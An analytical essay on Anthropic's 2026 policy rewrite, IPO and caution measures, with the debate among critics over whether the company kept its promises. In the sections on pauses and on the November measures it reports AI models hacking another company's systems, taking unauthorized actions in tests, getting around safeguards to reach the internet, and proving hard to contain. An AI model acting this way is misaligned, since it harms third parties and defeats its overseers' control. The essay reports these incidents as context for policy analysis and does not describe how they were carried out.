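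He generally aims to reduce risk as much as possible per unit of "business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but argues that a burdensome rule that achieves little takes safety staff away from better work, tempts people to satisfy only its wording, and turns them against safety rules in general. He therefore prefers goals that a company can reach with effort. The Roadmap has had some early success by this standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its deadline, although Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

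This partly answers a question Karnofsky left open in 2023 about how much caution a company may give up for a given amount of success. His rule helps a company choose between safety measures. But it doesn't set a level of danger at which the company must stop no matter what it would lose, and the old policy did, at least on paper.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic had led them to believe about the old one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects much of the argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very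 clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that Habryka chose a bad example but concedes the broader point, saying that he and many colleagues showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Since even people inside the company accept this, it is hard to blame the misunderstanding on careless readers.

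The commenter aysja wrote that people had relied on the promise to pause when making career decisions. She argued that they had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not remove the central mechanism. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. Thomas supported the critics more, saying that the policy had definitely helped to recruit people worried about safety, though he thought the disputed assurances about not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

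Habryka also argued that Anthropic had never really committed itself to anything if it could change the policy whenever it liked. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken a year of hard work, so "whenever it liked" was hardly accurate. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter, was not reassured, because Karnofsky had also said he wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier. McInnis has the stronger argument. A slow process can stop a company from abandoning a promise in a panic, but offers little protection once the leadership has decided the promise was a mistake.

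Critics also feared that dropping the commitment would set back regulation. Karnofsky believes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz pointed out that this is a reason for companies to make commitments rather than drop them. Karnofsky acknowledged that regulators might now dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk, and might also conclude that they cannot leave safety to the companies. He considered both conclusions largely true and did not want to keep a burdensome policy just to stop regulators from reaching them.

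McInnis thought that Anthropic was treating political will as something it could not influence. In his view, Amodei should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. In November 2026 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wants laws to slow it down.

Other critics pointed to financial interests. Habryka noted that the employees who had benefited from the policy's reputation were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and another commenter complained that people were debating Karnofsky's reasoning at length without mentioning his family's stake. Karnofsky had called the worry about bias legitimate the year before. Readers can judge his arguments about rivals and the grey zone for themselves, but they have only his word on how much pressure staff felt and what security staff could have achieved, so the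 worry matters most there.

### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance outside Anthropic, initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the escape clause. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, explain why, and disclose more. They had never thought a pause was likely. Still, they wanted more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, and complained that Anthropic would mostly be evaluating its own work.

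Mowshowitz also thought it better to withdraw the promise early than to break it quietly later. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling, said that the old policy was unworkable and that pausing because of it would have been a mistake. But both men insist that a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when breaking it is right. Only public anger enforced the old commitments, and Mowshowitz objects that Karnofsky treats that anger as one more reason to avoid making them. Mowshowitz now reads everything in the policy as a statement of intent and thinks Anthropic should stop using the word "committed".

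Mowshowitz has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. In November the company delayed its next model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Karnofsky can fairly say he did not reverse himself on binding promises. In early 2023 he advised companies to keep their commitments non-binding, his later writing on these policies discussed escape clauses, and Habryka exempts him from the charge of misleading people. He did change his mind about how strongly a company should warn others when it goes ahead despite the danger. METR's clause would have required the company to tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks such language was based on an overestimate of both the evidence and the political appetite for caution.

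His consistency does not excuse Anthropic, though. The company published the promise more than a year before he joined, and its employees cited it to critics who doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

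## What did Anthropic give up for caution in 2026, and how do observers judge it?

Anthropic announced the delay to its next model on 30 November 2026, 11 days after its shares began trading. It had applied to sell shares on 26 October. The initial public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share and was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put the company's initial value at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

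Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. According to the filing for the share sale and its amendments, run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, and the company had committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that roughly $800 billion of that is for computing power. He also notes that the company had raised $141 billion before the sale and still had $131 billion on hand.

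Anthropic has enough cash to cover the cost of some caution. But its spending commitments are about eleven times its run-rate revenue, so it probably needs years of fast growth to pay for them. A six-week delay has little effect on its ability to do so, but a pause of a year or two could have a large one.

### Who can choose caution over profit?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which reduces the risk of the shareholder lawsuits that worried Karnofsky in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Ordinary shareholders also have little say over who runs the company, because the seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board.

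The trust's majority is weaker than it sounds. Ortutay (2026) explains in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold most of those votes. The trust can nominate the seventh, who might break a tie, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve the appointment. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

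The experts Ortutay interviewed also thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She doubts people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about it.

*Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will now answer to its shareholders first. But Tangermann also quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor who told The Verge that the trust and the founders hold the real power, so people either trust them to balance society's interests or don't. Lipton's description fits the voting rules better. Outside investors can't outvote the founders, although they can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money. The founders are therefore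 fairly free to choose caution, without anyone else having much power to require it.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He linked to his public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company's draft AI bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, goes through the examples in that reply. Many of them look different under Karnofsky's test of whether the wish to succeed commercially would justify the same decision.

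The dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest to explain commercially. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic challenged the designations in court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills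 Kramer.

A company interested only in revenue would have had good reason to give way. But Anthropic did not refuse all military work. Tangermann writes that the Pentagon relied heavily on its technology during the war on Iran. The dispute also concerned how people use a model that does what they ask, so it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act if it suspected a profitable model was misaligned.

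Amodei also lists the company's strict filters against biological weapons. He says the company built them after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help an attacker, and that it has blocked possible attempts at misuse. The filters annoy some customers. But an attack carried out with Claude's help would also be a commercial disaster, so a company focused on profit would want filters too, though perhaps looser ones.

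Anthropic loses revenue by refusing to sell to companies based in China, but the refusal makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude. Its support for chip export controls also handicaps them. Amodei says that backing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, was politically dangerous when regulation was unpopular, and that the company had argued for a stronger version. The risk was real, though the law binds Anthropic's rivals too. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the price of the share sale, to a public benefit fund. The gift is large, but it doesn't by itself make any model safer.

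Another of his examples is the delayed release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The company also suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks earlier in the year, but that does not count as a sacrifice for caution because it was complying with export controls (Fortune, 2026).

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive and does not suspect a hidden scheme behind them. But he thinks other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced Anthropic into several of the choices. This is a problem for Karnofsky's test, because an outsider who doesn't know what pressure a company was under can easily mistake a forced choice for a sacrifice.

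Calvin had his own list of nine items, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weakened Responsible Scaling Policy, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and called the deals and research spending ordinary business.

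They are ordinary business for a frontier company, but that does not answer Calvin's point, because critics blame this business for speeding up the AI race. Giving up some revenue elsewhere does not cancel the acceleration.

### Pauses after accidents

Few of the items on Amodei's list slowed AI development, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down for a while. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

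Anthropic's pause was apparently longer, but that is weak evidence of which company is more careful. Both stopped after their own models had taken harmful or unauthorized actions in the real world, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares. Legal risk and embarrassment would have given even an incautious company a reason to stop. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) describes another reaction to an accident, in which OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained internet access.

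Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns across the whole frontier that outsiders could verify, and he thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such accidents. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

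Amodei followed the letter with his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He proposed using embedded evaluators, having governments and industry jointly control the pace, and having the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, which did not require it to slow down.

The October filing took the same position. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thinks the company played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. According to his summary, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals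 without this.

### The November measures

A month later, Anthropic took several steps on its own that did slow it down, at least slightly. In his second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if necessary. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

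Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it harder to explain commercially than the summer's pauses. But the weights are also among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so any company that feared theft would have reason to do part of the work.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, the user Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on such an obvious deception. That is a reasonable guess, but an outside check of the company's training schedule would be stronger evidence.

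Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Of the November measures, this one most directly postpones revenue. The pause keeps new models away from criminals, but if the company's researchers continue to use them, it does little to slow the development of their successors or to reduce the risk that a model escapes control inside the company.

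Many of Anthropic's own employees were worried about both problems. On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back, and six days later it did both. A dangerous release could also have been very expensive for a newly listed company, so the commercial case for waiting was stronger than it looks.

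The 14-day wait is the measure customers are least likely to notice. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The delay doesn't benefit customers, and it slows the self-improvement on which Anthropic's business plan depends. It may help Amodei argue for a rule that would also bind his competitors, but by Karnofsky's test it is one of the more informative things the company has done.

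Finally, Anthropic reassigned staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had already shifted about 150 product engineers to security since April. Skilled researchers are scarce, so this is a substantial sacrifice. Some of their new work will also please customers, who want secure products and models that follow instructions, but a company trying only to beat its competitors would probably have kept most of these people in their previous jobs.

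### Does caution pay for itself?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, but they clearly did not see the measures as a serious threat to profits. If caution is good for business, Anthropic can be more cautious without hurting its profits, but each cautious decision then reveals less by Karnofsky's test.

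Business customers are the most likely reason caution might be profitable. A bank or hospital could lose a lot if a model leaks data or attacks other computers, so it may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. Nolan thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable model.

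Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that its models had become less attractive compared with its rivals'. He mentions customers' dislike of several Claude models, problems with data retention and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers may well value caution, but apparently not enough to make up for a weaker product. Kreps sees similar pressure from Chinese open-source models that will answer almost anything, and wonders whether American companies will rethink some of their guardrails in response.

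### How substantial was the delay?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, agreed that Anthropic was making a real sacrifice, particularly by moving researchers away from capabilities. He also defended its refusal to stop completely, arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has roughly an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when someone else does.

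The AI Futures Project's estimate is much less flattering. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculates that the six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Lifland considers the 14-day wait more useful. He estimates that if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

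Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. That makes the bargain uncomfortable, because the company bears a commercial cost and the public gets only a few extra days to prepare.

Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risks as small as Amodei hopes would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal, and resume it only if negotiations failed. He still calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction.

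### Critics, leavers and Anthropic's replies

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he thinks the company fails by its own standards. He is unsure whether it can be right to build such a dangerous technology because others would do it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. Eleven days after Soares wrote this, Amodei did propose laws to change the situation in the second essay, though he still rejected a pause.

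A broader attack came on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people have signed, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry.

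What Anthropic told its investors supports the charge about self-improving AI well. The claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is less fair as a description of the February rewrite of its policy, which the company announced and defended in public. The signatures are hard to interpret as support for a slowdown, because the signers include both Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should advance faster.

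Some of the sharpest criticism came from former employees. On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he believed AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). He thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei suggested that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, but Coxon rejected this almost immediately. On the day of the share sale, he spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

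Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, but considered current models low-risk. Amodei told the audience at the share sale that an "obsession with safety" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

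In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If safety-minded researchers follow his advice, Anthropic will lose the recruiting advantage that Karnofsky expected caution to bring, along with many of the employees most likely to object when it takes too large a risk.
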